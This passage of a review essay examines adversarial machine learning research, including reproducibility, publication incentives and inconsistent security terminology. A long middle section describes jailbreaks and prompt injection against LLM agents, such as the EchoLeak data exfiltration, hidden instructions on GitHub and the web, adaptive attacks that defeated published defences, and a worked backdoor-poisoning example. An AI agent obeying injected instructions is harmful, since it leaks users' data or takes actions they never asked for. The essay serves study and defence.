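Legal risk is another plausible cause, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Wang and colleagues agreed not to say which cars they had tested, and the researchers who sent malware through Gmail first asked the Gmail team for permission. Testing a real product can therefore require negotiation, but these cases don't show how often negotiations fail, and a survey of published papers would miss any experiments that a company or a university's lawyers prevented.

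### Results that others can't repeat

Researchers can build on an experiment more easily if they can repeat it, which is harder without the original code. Shen and colleagues found public code for only 7 of the 34 driving papers from security conferences in their review. Among papers on sensor attacks, the figure was 1 in 12. By comparison, more than half of the driving papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences had released their code.

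Shen and colleagues think hardware is a more likely reason than a secretive culture among security researchers. About half of the speech recognition papers at the same security conferences also came with code, which suggests that secrecy is not the reason. To repeat an attack that fires a laser at a car's sensor, another team needs the circuit diagram, a list of parts and the exact procedure, as well as the software. When Shin and colleagues published these details for their laser attack, other groups could reproduce it. One of those groups later created the false obstacles that could make a simulated car brake.

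Poor reproducibility still limits research on objects that fool laser-based detectors, according to *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025). The paper proposes a common procedure that doesn't depend on a particular device and tests it with a 3D-printed object and a small car.

But research that needs only a computer is also often hard to repeat. Olszewski and colleagues spent more than eight person-years checking nearly 750 papers on machine learning in security, published from 2013 to 2022. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that only 40% of the papers came with code or other materials, and that 44% of those materials ran. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share that ran at 46%, and adds that only 20% of the code the team tested produced the published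 results.

Defences tested on standard datasets can also be hard to reuse. Sharma and colleagues selected 35 published defences, covering privacy and fairness as well as adversarial examples. About 30% had no public code or other materials, and the team could fit only 11 of the 35 into its tool. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) say in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that many standard tests of robustness rely on mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computing, which can make the results misleading. They introduce a benchmark that ranks attacks under the same conditions.

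Poor reproducibility therefore can't explain the gap by itself. The difference is probably how much work a repair takes. A team that finds a bug in an image attack can fix the code and rerun it the same day, whereas a team without the right laser has to build one.

Apruzzese and colleagues conjecture that some researchers withhold code because they fear criticism. About half of the 88 papers had released theirs. They argue that openness is worth the risk, citing DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defences. Other researchers found flaws in its published evaluation, partly because its developers had released the code, and the field learned from the mistakes. Fear of criticism wouldn't explain why researchers prefer bounded attacks, however, since publishing code for those invites the same criticism.

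### What conferences publish

Conferences may also favour some kinds of research over others. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, took 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and classified the papers they cited. The result was 1,162 papers, of which 644 mainly presented attacks and 518 mainly presented defences. At security venues, attacks outnumbered defences by 2.10 to 1. At AI venues the ratio was 1.12 to 1, but this average conceals a large difference between computer vision and the rest:

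| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
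| AAAI | AI | 0.71 |

This study counts attack papers without regard to how realistic the attacks are. A paper about changing pixels in an image file counts the same as one about putting stickers on a car, so the figures can't show that conferences prefer unrealistic work.

They also depend on which reviews are included. If a paper counts once for each review that cites it, the 16 reviews cite 787 attacks and 563 defences, a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out a review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attacks and 5 defences, lowers the ratio to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead, which cites 19 attacks and 162 defences, raises it to 1.92. The certified robustness review may also account for much of the apparent balance at AI venues, where many papers on certification appear. The preference for attacks at security conferences is better supported, because 72% of the 88 papers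 that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed were also about attacks.

Zhang argues that the imbalance has several causes. An attack paper only needs to show that one system fails under some conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks on many models. Every new product also gives attackers something new to break. Remarks in the reviews support these arguments, but the citation counts don't test them.

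A preference for new targets, if it exists, could make attack research more or less realistic. It rewards the first team to attack a commercial car, but gives the next team little reason to repeat the attack on other cars or in the rain, which would show whether the attack matters.

Reviewers may also like benchmarks because they can easily compare a paper's main result with earlier ones. This is plausible, but published papers can't show what reviewers rejected. Dyrmishi and colleagues suspect that a high success rate has become a condition of publication, since all 53 papers they examined reported one. They also think that leading security conferences encourage researchers to check that altered data is valid, which would help explain why 44 of the papers did. If so, reviewers can push authors towards realism by asking for it.

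The literature could also contain fewer realistic defences than companies use, because a company has little reason to describe its defences to attackers. Zhang quotes a review by Nayan and colleagues, who were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several ways of stealing a model, but such defences may exist. Such secrecy would not explain why academics so rarely test their own attacks on whole systems.

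### The argument for simple problems

Concentrating on simple problems may also be good scientific practice, because researchers make faster progress when they share a problem and can compare results. The bounded game lets them do both. On this view, realistic attacks have received less attention because nobody had yet turned them into problems that many groups could work on together.

Without shared tests, researchers studying attacks on tabular data have had trouble building on one another's results. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers, many on practical subjects such as fraud and network intrusion. The papers appeared in 46 different venues and proposed 61 attacks, only 21 of which had public code. Of 14 attacks that trained a model to generate adversarial examples, 12 used the same basic design with small variations, and many were proposed without being compared with the others.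 When one paper later compared several such designs, most did worse than the best gradient and search methods.

A simple test also allows experiments on a scale that would be impractical with vehicles. Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of defences on CIFAR-10 and found that applying two defences in a different order can change how well they work. They would probably not have found this if each combination had required a physical test.

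The argument's weakness is that it assumes progress on the simple problem will carry over to the real one. Shen and colleagues tested stop sign attacks in a driving simulator under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the sign detector often contradicted the results for the car. They also cite an estimate by Jia and colleagues that an attack can fool a car's object detector 98% of the time without affecting its object tracking. Researchers could therefore spend years raising the success rate against detectors without learning much about which attacks endanger a car.

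Work on drones and speech recognition suggests that researchers can sometimes have both realism and comparability. Shen and colleagues built their simulator platform, PASS, to offer both for driving. It gives every team the same roads, driving software and measures of success, so that a team can add its own attack without building the rest. Tools like this should lead many more researchers to test whole systems if cost and the lack of common tests were the main obstacles, but they will make less difference if publication incentives matter more. The driving review covers papers only up to early 2022, so repeating its count on newer papers would help show which explanation is better.

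## Did language models close the gap?

Much of adversarial machine learning has turned from image classifiers to large language models. When a company connects these models to tools such as email or a web browser, they work as *agents* that carry out tasks. Some obstacles to realistic research look smaller with language models. Anyone can buy access to the products, and an attack may be just a paragraph of English, so researchers need no test track or laser.

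Most of this work concerns two attacks. In a *jailbreak*, the user attacks the model by writing text that gets it to produce content its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for making explosives. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker puts instructions into something a model will read while working for someone else. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The assistant may follow it, because it receives the user's request and the emails as a single stream of text and has no reliable way to separate instructions from information.

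### An attacker who can write anything

In the bounded game for images, the budget keeps changes too small to alter the right answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (posted in 2025, published at ICML in 2026), point out that this doesn't apply to jailbreaks. The developer never wants the model to explain how to make explosives, whatever the user types, so there is no original input to measure a distance from.

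Attackers can invent a fictional setting, split a request into harmless-looking questions or bury it in a very long text. If they can download the model, they can also retrain it. It is also unclear what counts as an attack. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output without having found a weakness.

"Harmful" has no formal definition either. Early papers searched the model's reply for set phrases, and later ones usually ask a second language model to judge it. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless. An attacker may also be able to fool the judge. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful replies, so the defence can get a near-perfect score without being secure. Human judges have trouble as well, since few people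 can tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

Companies also update their models and filters without announcing it, so a team repeating an experiment may be testing a different system.

### Why Rando and colleagues see no progress

Rando and colleagues conclude that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Prompt injection has six of the seven difficulties they list, but it is easier in one respect because the attacker's goal is often clear and anyone can check whether it was met, for example whether the agent sent an email. The attacker's freedom is still hard to define. The injected text can be in any material the agent reads and look like anything that belongs there, which makes it difficult to design a standard simplified problem.

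Finding attacks by optimization is harder for text than for images because text doesn't change smoothly. An image attack can move every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a text attack has to replace one word or word fragment with another. One well-known gradient method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 word fragments. Skilled people regularly do better by trial and error. The difficulty also hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a program that can produce strong attacks on demand. Without one, developers mainly train against attacks they already know.

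A fair evaluation needs an agent with realistic tools, accounts and documents. These are expensive to build, so researchers use simulations.

Rando and colleagues propose that every paper state whether its purpose is to study a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Demonstrating a real vulnerability can be valuable without an exact measure of harm, provided the danger is clear and immediate. Papers aimed at understanding should work on formal, well-defined sub-problems, as research on bounded perturbations did. Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't make progress on carefully limited problems have little hope of making progress on vague ones.

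Their own example cuts both ways. As they acknowledge, robustness to bounded perturbations is still unsolved after a decade of well-defined research.

### The case that this is progress

Rando and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that the field looks less orderly because it has finally taken on real security problems, for which bounded perturbations were always a stand-in. Researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as restricting jailbreaks to a short prefix, but they have mostly chosen to study attackers without such limits. These researchers test products in daily use, and a vulnerability they report can lead to a fix.

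*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives a history that further supports this view. In computer security and cryptography, the best attacks have rarely come from an algorithm alone, and people usually find them with the help of software. Image classifiers were the exception, because a program that needed little compute could break them far better than any person. On this reading, the loss of automatic attacks and a single score is a return to normal. Operating systems still become harder to break into, even though no single number measures their security.

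Supporters can add that newer language models resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement in the worst case. They also warn that the layers of filters companies put around their models make the models harder for outsiders to test.

If the opposing view is right, researchers should be studying attacks that people really attempt, and their tests should give a fair idea of how deployed agents will behave.

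### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

There is good evidence that deployed products are vulnerable. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An outsider could extract a company's data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking anything. The email got past a classifier built to catch prompt injections and a rule that removed links, so the attack succeeded at the system level. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft had fixed it by June. He had already seen the same basic pattern in a dozen products, each of which combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out.

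Researchers found that flaw, but other people attempt prompt injection too. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

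Two large searches give an idea of how common such text is. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examined about 143 million items on GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. Many projects use agents to sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and anyone with an account can write a report. The study looked for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. It found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. A single account had planted 11 of them as bait in its own projects.

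Some of the attackers had researched their targets. More than half of the attacks were aimed at a project's own agents, and one in five included the actual names of the agent's tools or output fields, which are often public on GitHub.

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 texts to five models acting as the targeted agents, with fake tools that recorded what each model tried to do. Four models never complied, and the fifth, a small and fast one, complied with eight. None complied once the researchers had removed the hidden text. The eight successes matter because small models are a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new bug report. But each model responded only once to each text, and the test left out the real projects' instructions and safeguards, so it didn't measure a success rate for deployed agents. The search also missed any attack written in visible text.

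On the wider web, site operators write most of the instructions aimed at AI systems. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources, and confirmed about 15,400 such instructions. Site operators had written 81% of those in the main collection. Many were meant to protect the site's content or expose automated visitors. In tests with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text.

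Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. The number may be this low partly because the researchers searched for known phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, and would have missed subtler wording. Nakibly and Babo ran a similar search on a month of GitHub text. Of the 123 matches left after filtering, 116 were false alarms, including security discussions that quoted attacks.

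So people outside research do attempt prompt injection, whereas the phishing logs could not show that they attempt gradient attacks. But both searches counted attempts, so they don't show how often deployed agents were compromised.

### Testing agents in simulation

The second prediction, that tests resemble deployment, holds up less well. AgentDojo, a widely used test, simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. It pairs everyday tasks with attackers' goals in over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary code then checks the outcome, such as whether money has moved to the wrong account, so no judge model is needed.

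AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks, though, so a defence can learn to recognise their wording. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences alter the prompt, one by marking which text comes from outside and the other by repeating the user's request after that text. Adapting the attacks raised the success rate against these two from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's own attacks to over 95%.

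Those attackers had a great deal of computing power, and some had full access to the model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker with much less of both. A language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and uses that to write the next one. It has no access to the target's weights and isn't told which defence is in place. One filter that had blocked every fixed attack on a small model let through 28% of these adaptive attacks. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exceptionally powerful attacker, although few real attackers would get such regular feedback.

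The simulated tasks are also too simple. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts. The simulation also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. A defence can therefore do well by making the agent ignore every third-party instruction and stick to its first plan. Some of AgentDojo's attacks appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, where an outsider couldn't normally write.

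Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain at least one helpful instruction. Results for agents using GPT-4o, an older model, were:

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text from outside | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.7% |
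| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks any departures | 30.0% | 0.8% |

The defences that blocked the attacks also prevented much of the legitimate work. Some of the researchers who tested them had developed DRIFT, which preserved the most usefulness among the secure options, but they had also developed PIGuard, which did badly. The researchers concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models and that their 60 tasks fall far short of real use.

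Small details of a simulation can change the result too. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), an injection made agents fail 3.6% of their otherwise successful runs when it was in an email, but 24.3% when it was in a text message.

Researchers can also test models with human attackers instead of fixed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run with AI companies and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

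Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers call this more permissive than typical real conditions. These conditions are more realistic for open projects on GitHub, where attackers can read much of an agent's setup.

A low success rate per attempt can also make a defence look much stronger than it is against an attacker who can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have succeeded in 99% of cases, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

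### Security outside the model

Another group of researchers assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model and designs the rest of the system to limit the damage. Narisetty and colleagues compare these attacks with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved it by fixing the command's structure before inserting the user's text, not by getting better at spotting malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so for agents the separation has to happen outside the model.

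*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. Suppose a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Before it reads the calendar, the agent commits to two steps, reading today's entries and emailing them to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry then can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

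Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. If the agent's context combines data with different labels, the context takes the more restrictive ones. Before any important action, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy, such as a rule that the agent may not email outsiders after reading untrusted text. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can store untrusted text in a variable that the main model passes along without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can extract facts from the text in a fixed format.

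This work supplies the kind of formal problem that Rando and colleagues ask for, but about the system and not the model alone. Costa and colleagues call a task *data independent* if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data turns out to be. In simplified notation, with S(d) as the set of action sequences that solve the task when the agent's data is d, this means

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

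An agent whose main model never learns anything from the data can only perform data-independent tasks, such as sending today's schedule. It can't complete everything on a to-do list, because it would have to read the list to find out what to do.

That largely explains CaMeL's two sets of results. In its original tests, it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. On *AgentDyn*, where every task depends on what the agent finds along the way, it completed none. Real work presumably lies between the two benchmarks, and a company would need to know where before it could choose a defence. Ma and colleagues found a similar conflict from the attacker's side. Injections succeeded far more often when users let the content determine the agent's action, as in "do what this email asks", yet much of an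 agent's appeal is that users can leave such decisions to it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, but it was vulnerable without the policy checks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) points out that guarantees of this kind depend on a specification that somebody has to supply. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, a system that labels all user input as trusted will mislabel that text.

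Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly tested these designs on fixed attacks, just as they did with the earlier defences that later broke. Early results against adaptive attacks are better this time. In their own experiment, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get round it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That was one handmade attack on a small, weak model, but Ma and colleagues found something similar. Of the ten defences they tested, five almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on an agent using a small model, and their adaptive attacker weakened all of those five except Progent.

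### Fixed prompts as the new pixel budget

A fixed list of malicious prompts, with another model to score the replies, now serves much the same purpose as the pixel budget once did. It is easy to run and gives every paper a comparable number, but real attackers have no reason to keep to it. In one way it is a worse proxy than a pixel budget, because it covers only its own entries and not every possible change up to a certain size. A defence that blocks every prompt on the list may block nothing else, and its developers can describe any new attack as outside the test. Nasr and colleagues therefore call adaptive testing of language model defences "strictly *worse*" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier.

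The gap has therefore reappeared in research on language models, though it is narrower than before. Companies that sell the models help run competitions to attack them, and attacks on GitHub use the same basic method as those in the benchmarks. The gap is now clearest in defences. Li and colleagues surveyed recent papers from leading AI and security conferences and found that 79% of the work in their area concerned defences, almost none of which were ready to deploy.

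Strong tests and realistic tests can still favour different defences. Removing hidden comments before an agent reads a bug report takes very little code, and it stopped all eight attacks that had worked in the GitHub replay. It would be almost useless against an attacker who adapts, since they could put the same instructions in the visible text, though the project's maintainers might notice them there.

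## How the same words came to mean different things

Adversarial machine learning borrowed much of its vocabulary from computer security, and several words changed meaning. A researcher and a security engineer can therefore agree on a sentence but understand it differently. Published papers and interviews contain clear examples of this confusion, but there is much less evidence that it has made any system less secure.

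### Threat model

In machine learning papers, the threat model is often just a limit on the attacker, such as "ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 by someone who knows the weights". Security engineers use the term for an analysis of a whole system, including what is worth protecting, who might attack it and how they could get in. They may work through a checklist such as STRIDE, which covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An engineer who reads that a malware detector is "secure under our threat model" could assume that the researchers had considered stolen passwords, when they had considered only small changes to files.

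The 2022 disagreement between Konstantin Berlin of Sophos and Battista Biggio was partly of this kind. Berlin was judging attacks on a complete product. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Biggio eventually wrote that his group had never thought of getting past a real anti-virus product and had only wanted to show that some designs, such as models that read a file's raw bytes, were much less secure than others.

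### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Apruzzese and colleagues compared how papers on evasion define these labels. The examples below come from papers by Co, Shan, Hui, Xiao, Suya and their respective colleagues.

| Paper | Label | What the attacker knows about the model | What the attacker knows about the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co | White-box | Architecture and parameters | Everything |
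| Shan | White-box | Architecture and parameters | Nothing |
| Hui | Grey-box | Almost everything | Nothing |
| Xiao | White-box | Architecture and parameters | Not stated |
| Co | Black-box | Nothing | Nothing, and has no similar data |
| Suya | Black-box | Not the parameters | May have similar data, or models trained for the same task |

Hui's grey-box attacker is essentially Shan's white-box attacker. If two teams test their defences against this attacker under different labels, the team that writes "white-box" will appear to have passed a harder test. Suya's black-box attacker has similar data or models from which to build a transfer attack, while Co's has neither. Some papers add a "no-box" attacker but define it differently. For Li and colleagues, this attacker can't query the model but knows some of its training data and has a substitute model, while for Abdullah and colleagues, the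 attacker knows nothing.

Papers are also vague about which parts of a system the "box" includes. In security, a white-box test usually gives the tester the code of the whole product. Zhao and colleagues aimed to attack "real world object detectors", but their white-box and black-box attackers differ only in what they know about one model. A customer who hears that a product passed a white-box test might wrongly assume that the testers also studied its preprocessing and hand-written rules.

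### Access

Security engineers normally grant access to do something specific, such as read a file, change it or run a program. Machine learning papers often don't say what an attacker's access allows. Shan and colleagues gave their attacker "direct access" to a model without saying whether the attacker could alter it. Suya and colleagues wrote in one sentence that their attacker had no access to the target model but had API access to it, meaning the attacker could send it inputs and see the outputs. Most papers on attacks through an API say only that the model returns "a probability", so readers can't tell whether the attacker sees one score or a score for every label.

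Good passwords don't protect a model from attacks that need only the queries any customer can send. An engineer who associates "access" with a break-in may conclude that passwords are enough.

### Evasion and poisoning

Suppose a criminal wants to get ransomware past a malware detector, and the detector's makers regularly retrain it on files from a public sharing site.

1. The criminal takes harmless programs, inserts the same unusual string of text into each one and uploads them to the site.
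2. Existing anti-virus products correctly label the programs harmless.
3. The detector trains on them and learns to treat the string as a strong sign of a harmless program.
4. The criminal adds the string to the ransomware, and the detector lets it through.

Severi and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this type on detectors for Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A machine learning researcher would call the attack backdoor poisoning because it corrupts the training data, while a security analyst would call it evasion because malware got past a detector. Apruzzese and colleagues agree with the analyst. They argue that real attackers don't want to poison a dataset for its own sake, so "evasion" should refer only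 to the attacker's goal, and poisoning is one way to reach it.

Each name leaves out something the defender needs to know. "Poisoning" doesn't specify the attacker's goal, which could equally be to make a spam filter block legitimate mail, as in the 2008 attack on SpamBayes. "Evasion" doesn't indicate that the training data needs checking, so if a company asks for a test against evasion, researchers might try only files altered after training and miss a backdoor planted through the training data. The choice of name also affects statistics. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, 52% studied evasion in the machine learning sense and about 20% studied poisoning. If the survey had classified papers by the attacker's goal, some of the poisoning papers would have counted as evasion.

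Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" in both senses. They define an evasion attack as one that generates adversarial examples, often by making minimal changes to an input. But their real-world cases include more than 80,000 attempts to fool ID.me, a face recognition service, in the second half of 2020. To claim unemployment benefits, people wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures of somebody else. A face recognition model may correctly identify a picture of somebody else, so showing one is evasion only in the security sense.

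### Adversarial

The phrase "adversarial attack" puzzles security practitioners, because every attack has an adversary. Apruzzese and colleagues asked practitioners whether they tested their systems against adversarial attacks, meaning attacks that exploit adversarial examples. Some asked in reply whether there was any other kind. Others, when asked whether the attacks they faced were adversarial, said of course they were. A survey that used the phrase without explaining it could record password thefts as attacks on machine learning.

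"Adversarial example" also has competing definitions. Gilmer and colleagues count any input that an attacker designed to cause an error. The glossary by Vassilev and colleagues requires a modified input. Apruzzese and colleagues' formal definition also requires that the model classified the original correctly and that the right answer hasn't changed. If somebody wrote a phishing page from scratch and it fooled a detector, it would meet only Gilmer and colleagues' definition.

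This difference in meaning has already affected how researchers report each other's evidence. Vassilev and colleagues describe the 100 candidate phishing pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' study as "100 adversarial examples". They also say that the attackers used simple methods such as cropping and blurring, so a careful reader won't be misled, but anyone who repeats only the number could be.

### Robustness, attack success and red teaming

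In much of the machine learning literature, a robust model is one with high robust accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues use the word more broadly, for systems that can withstand attacks on their security and privacy. A model with high robust accuracy may still reveal its training data in response to certain queries, which a buyer who takes "robust" in the broad sense won't expect.

"Attack success" can refer to events at different stages of the same attack. Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious files. The detector's model labels 80 of them harmless, but 50 of those no longer run, and a separate check blocks 20 of the remaining 30. A paper about the model could correctly report a success rate of 80%, although the attacker got only 10 working files through.

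In security, a red team acts as a real attacker and tries to break into an organisation by any route that works. For AI, Vassilev and colleagues define red teaming as structured testing for flaws, including undesirable behaviour and possible misuse. A company that has checked whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed the chatbot, even if nobody tried to steal customers' data through it. Conversely, red teams that attack machine learning systems often exploit gaps unrelated to the model, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, so a successful break-in doesn't show that anyone fooled the model.

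### What practitioners understand

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked with machine learning at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. In interviews averaging 40 minutes, participants described one of their projects, drew the steps from data to prediction, and discussed where somebody might attack it. The interviewers then presented specific attacks and asked how these would apply to the project.

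Several participants started by discussing an attack on machine learning but ended up describing ordinary computer security. One, when asked about evasion, said that the attacker would need to know how the company deployed its model and "which keys we use". Another discussed membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. This participant thought the attack was possible only if someone broke into the company's computers, but an attacker may need only ordinary queries to the model.

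The interviewers' questionnaire used "backdoor" to mean a hidden pattern that a model learns from its training data. Participant 11 took it to mean malicious code, and said the only way to put a backdoor into the company's models would be through "python modules that are somewhat wicked". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have shown that an attacker can poison a model by changing its source code without touching the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code as one way to plant a backdoor. Participant 11 was wrong to call it the only way, but had described a real attack that crosses the boundary the researchers were trying to draw.

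The participants distinguished between the two fields. Bieringer and colleagues labelled each topic in the transcripts and checked which labels appeared together. Model theft and code theft usually did. Data breaches and membership inference appeared together only twice, and 11 participants mentioned data breaches while only three mentioned membership inference. Participants also assumed ordinary threats were real but doubted attacks on learning. Seven of the 15 questioned whether real attackers would have the motive or ability to carry out such attacks, and four thought someone else was responsible for preventing them.

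Formal knowledge of the subject made little visible difference. One participant who reported a high level of knowledge about attacks on learning seemed to think that poisoning applied specifically to neural networks. Another, who reported none, correctly explained how someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and training a new model on the outputs.

None of this shows that the confusion led to weaker defences. All 13 participants who mentioned a defence named an ordinary one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight of them also named a measure that makes attacks on machine learning harder, though some used it for another reason. Three companies, for instance, had people check their systems' work but didn't think of this as a security measure.

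The study is small, and its results depend on how the researchers interpreted what people said. Two multinational companies refused to take part, so the findings may not apply to firms with large security departments. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reports that in a separate survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack, including evasion and poisoning. Those practitioners didn't know the terms, which is a different problem from misunderstanding them and is simpler to fix.

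More recent evidence comes from Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. They surveyed 12 professionals online, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. They tested whether people with a background in security, privacy or machine learning were more concerned about attacks on learning:

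| Background | p-values for the two measures |
|---|---|
| Security | 0.017 and 0.035 |
| Machine learning | 0.101 and 0.056 |
| Privacy | 0.06 and 0.001 |

Kakkad and colleagues conclude that a security background is associated with concern and a machine learning background is not. This is plausible, but a sample of 12 people is too small to establish it. Ten of them had worked in machine learning, which left only two for comparison. With six tests, a standard correction for multiple testing would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, and only one of the privacy results would pass. Some of the paper's percentages are also impossible with 12 people, such as the "about 95%" who had worked with learning algorithms.

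In the second part of the study, 15 students tried two capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles that reveal a hidden code when solved. In the harder one, they had to poison a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one cookie for another product. Nine had previously learned about attacking websites from such puzzles, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning. After the challenges, more students disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. The study had no comparison group, and the students had volunteered as security or puzzle enthusiasts.

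Neither part tested whether people understood the terms. But the paper's own review of defences may contain a mix-up, because it begins with generative adversarial networks, which were not designed to stop attackers. In these networks, two models train against each other so that one learns to produce realistic data.

### Proposed repairs

Researchers and standards bodies have tried to fix different parts of the problem. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that security teams can use in addition to NIST's taxonomy.

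| Proposal | What it standardises | Who it is for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stated per component | How a paper describes the attacker | Mainly researchers | How much "limited" knowledge is |
| NIST taxonomy | Names and numbers for attacks, and lists of goals and capabilities | People who build, deploy, assess or govern AI systems | Ordinary attacks on the computers that run the AI, and which risks matter most |
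| MITRE ATLAS | Descriptions of attack techniques and cases | Mainly security teams | How often criminals use each technique |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of AI failures | Researchers and the public | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Vulnerability reports | Identifiers and severity scores for flaws in particular products | Software makers and their customers | Weaknesses that many models share and no single update can fix |

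Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to stop using the box labels. A paper should instead say whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and whether they can read it, change it or only send it inputs. For the ransomware case, a paper could say:

- **Training data:** limited knowledge. The attacker knows which site the files come from and can add files, but can't choose their labels.
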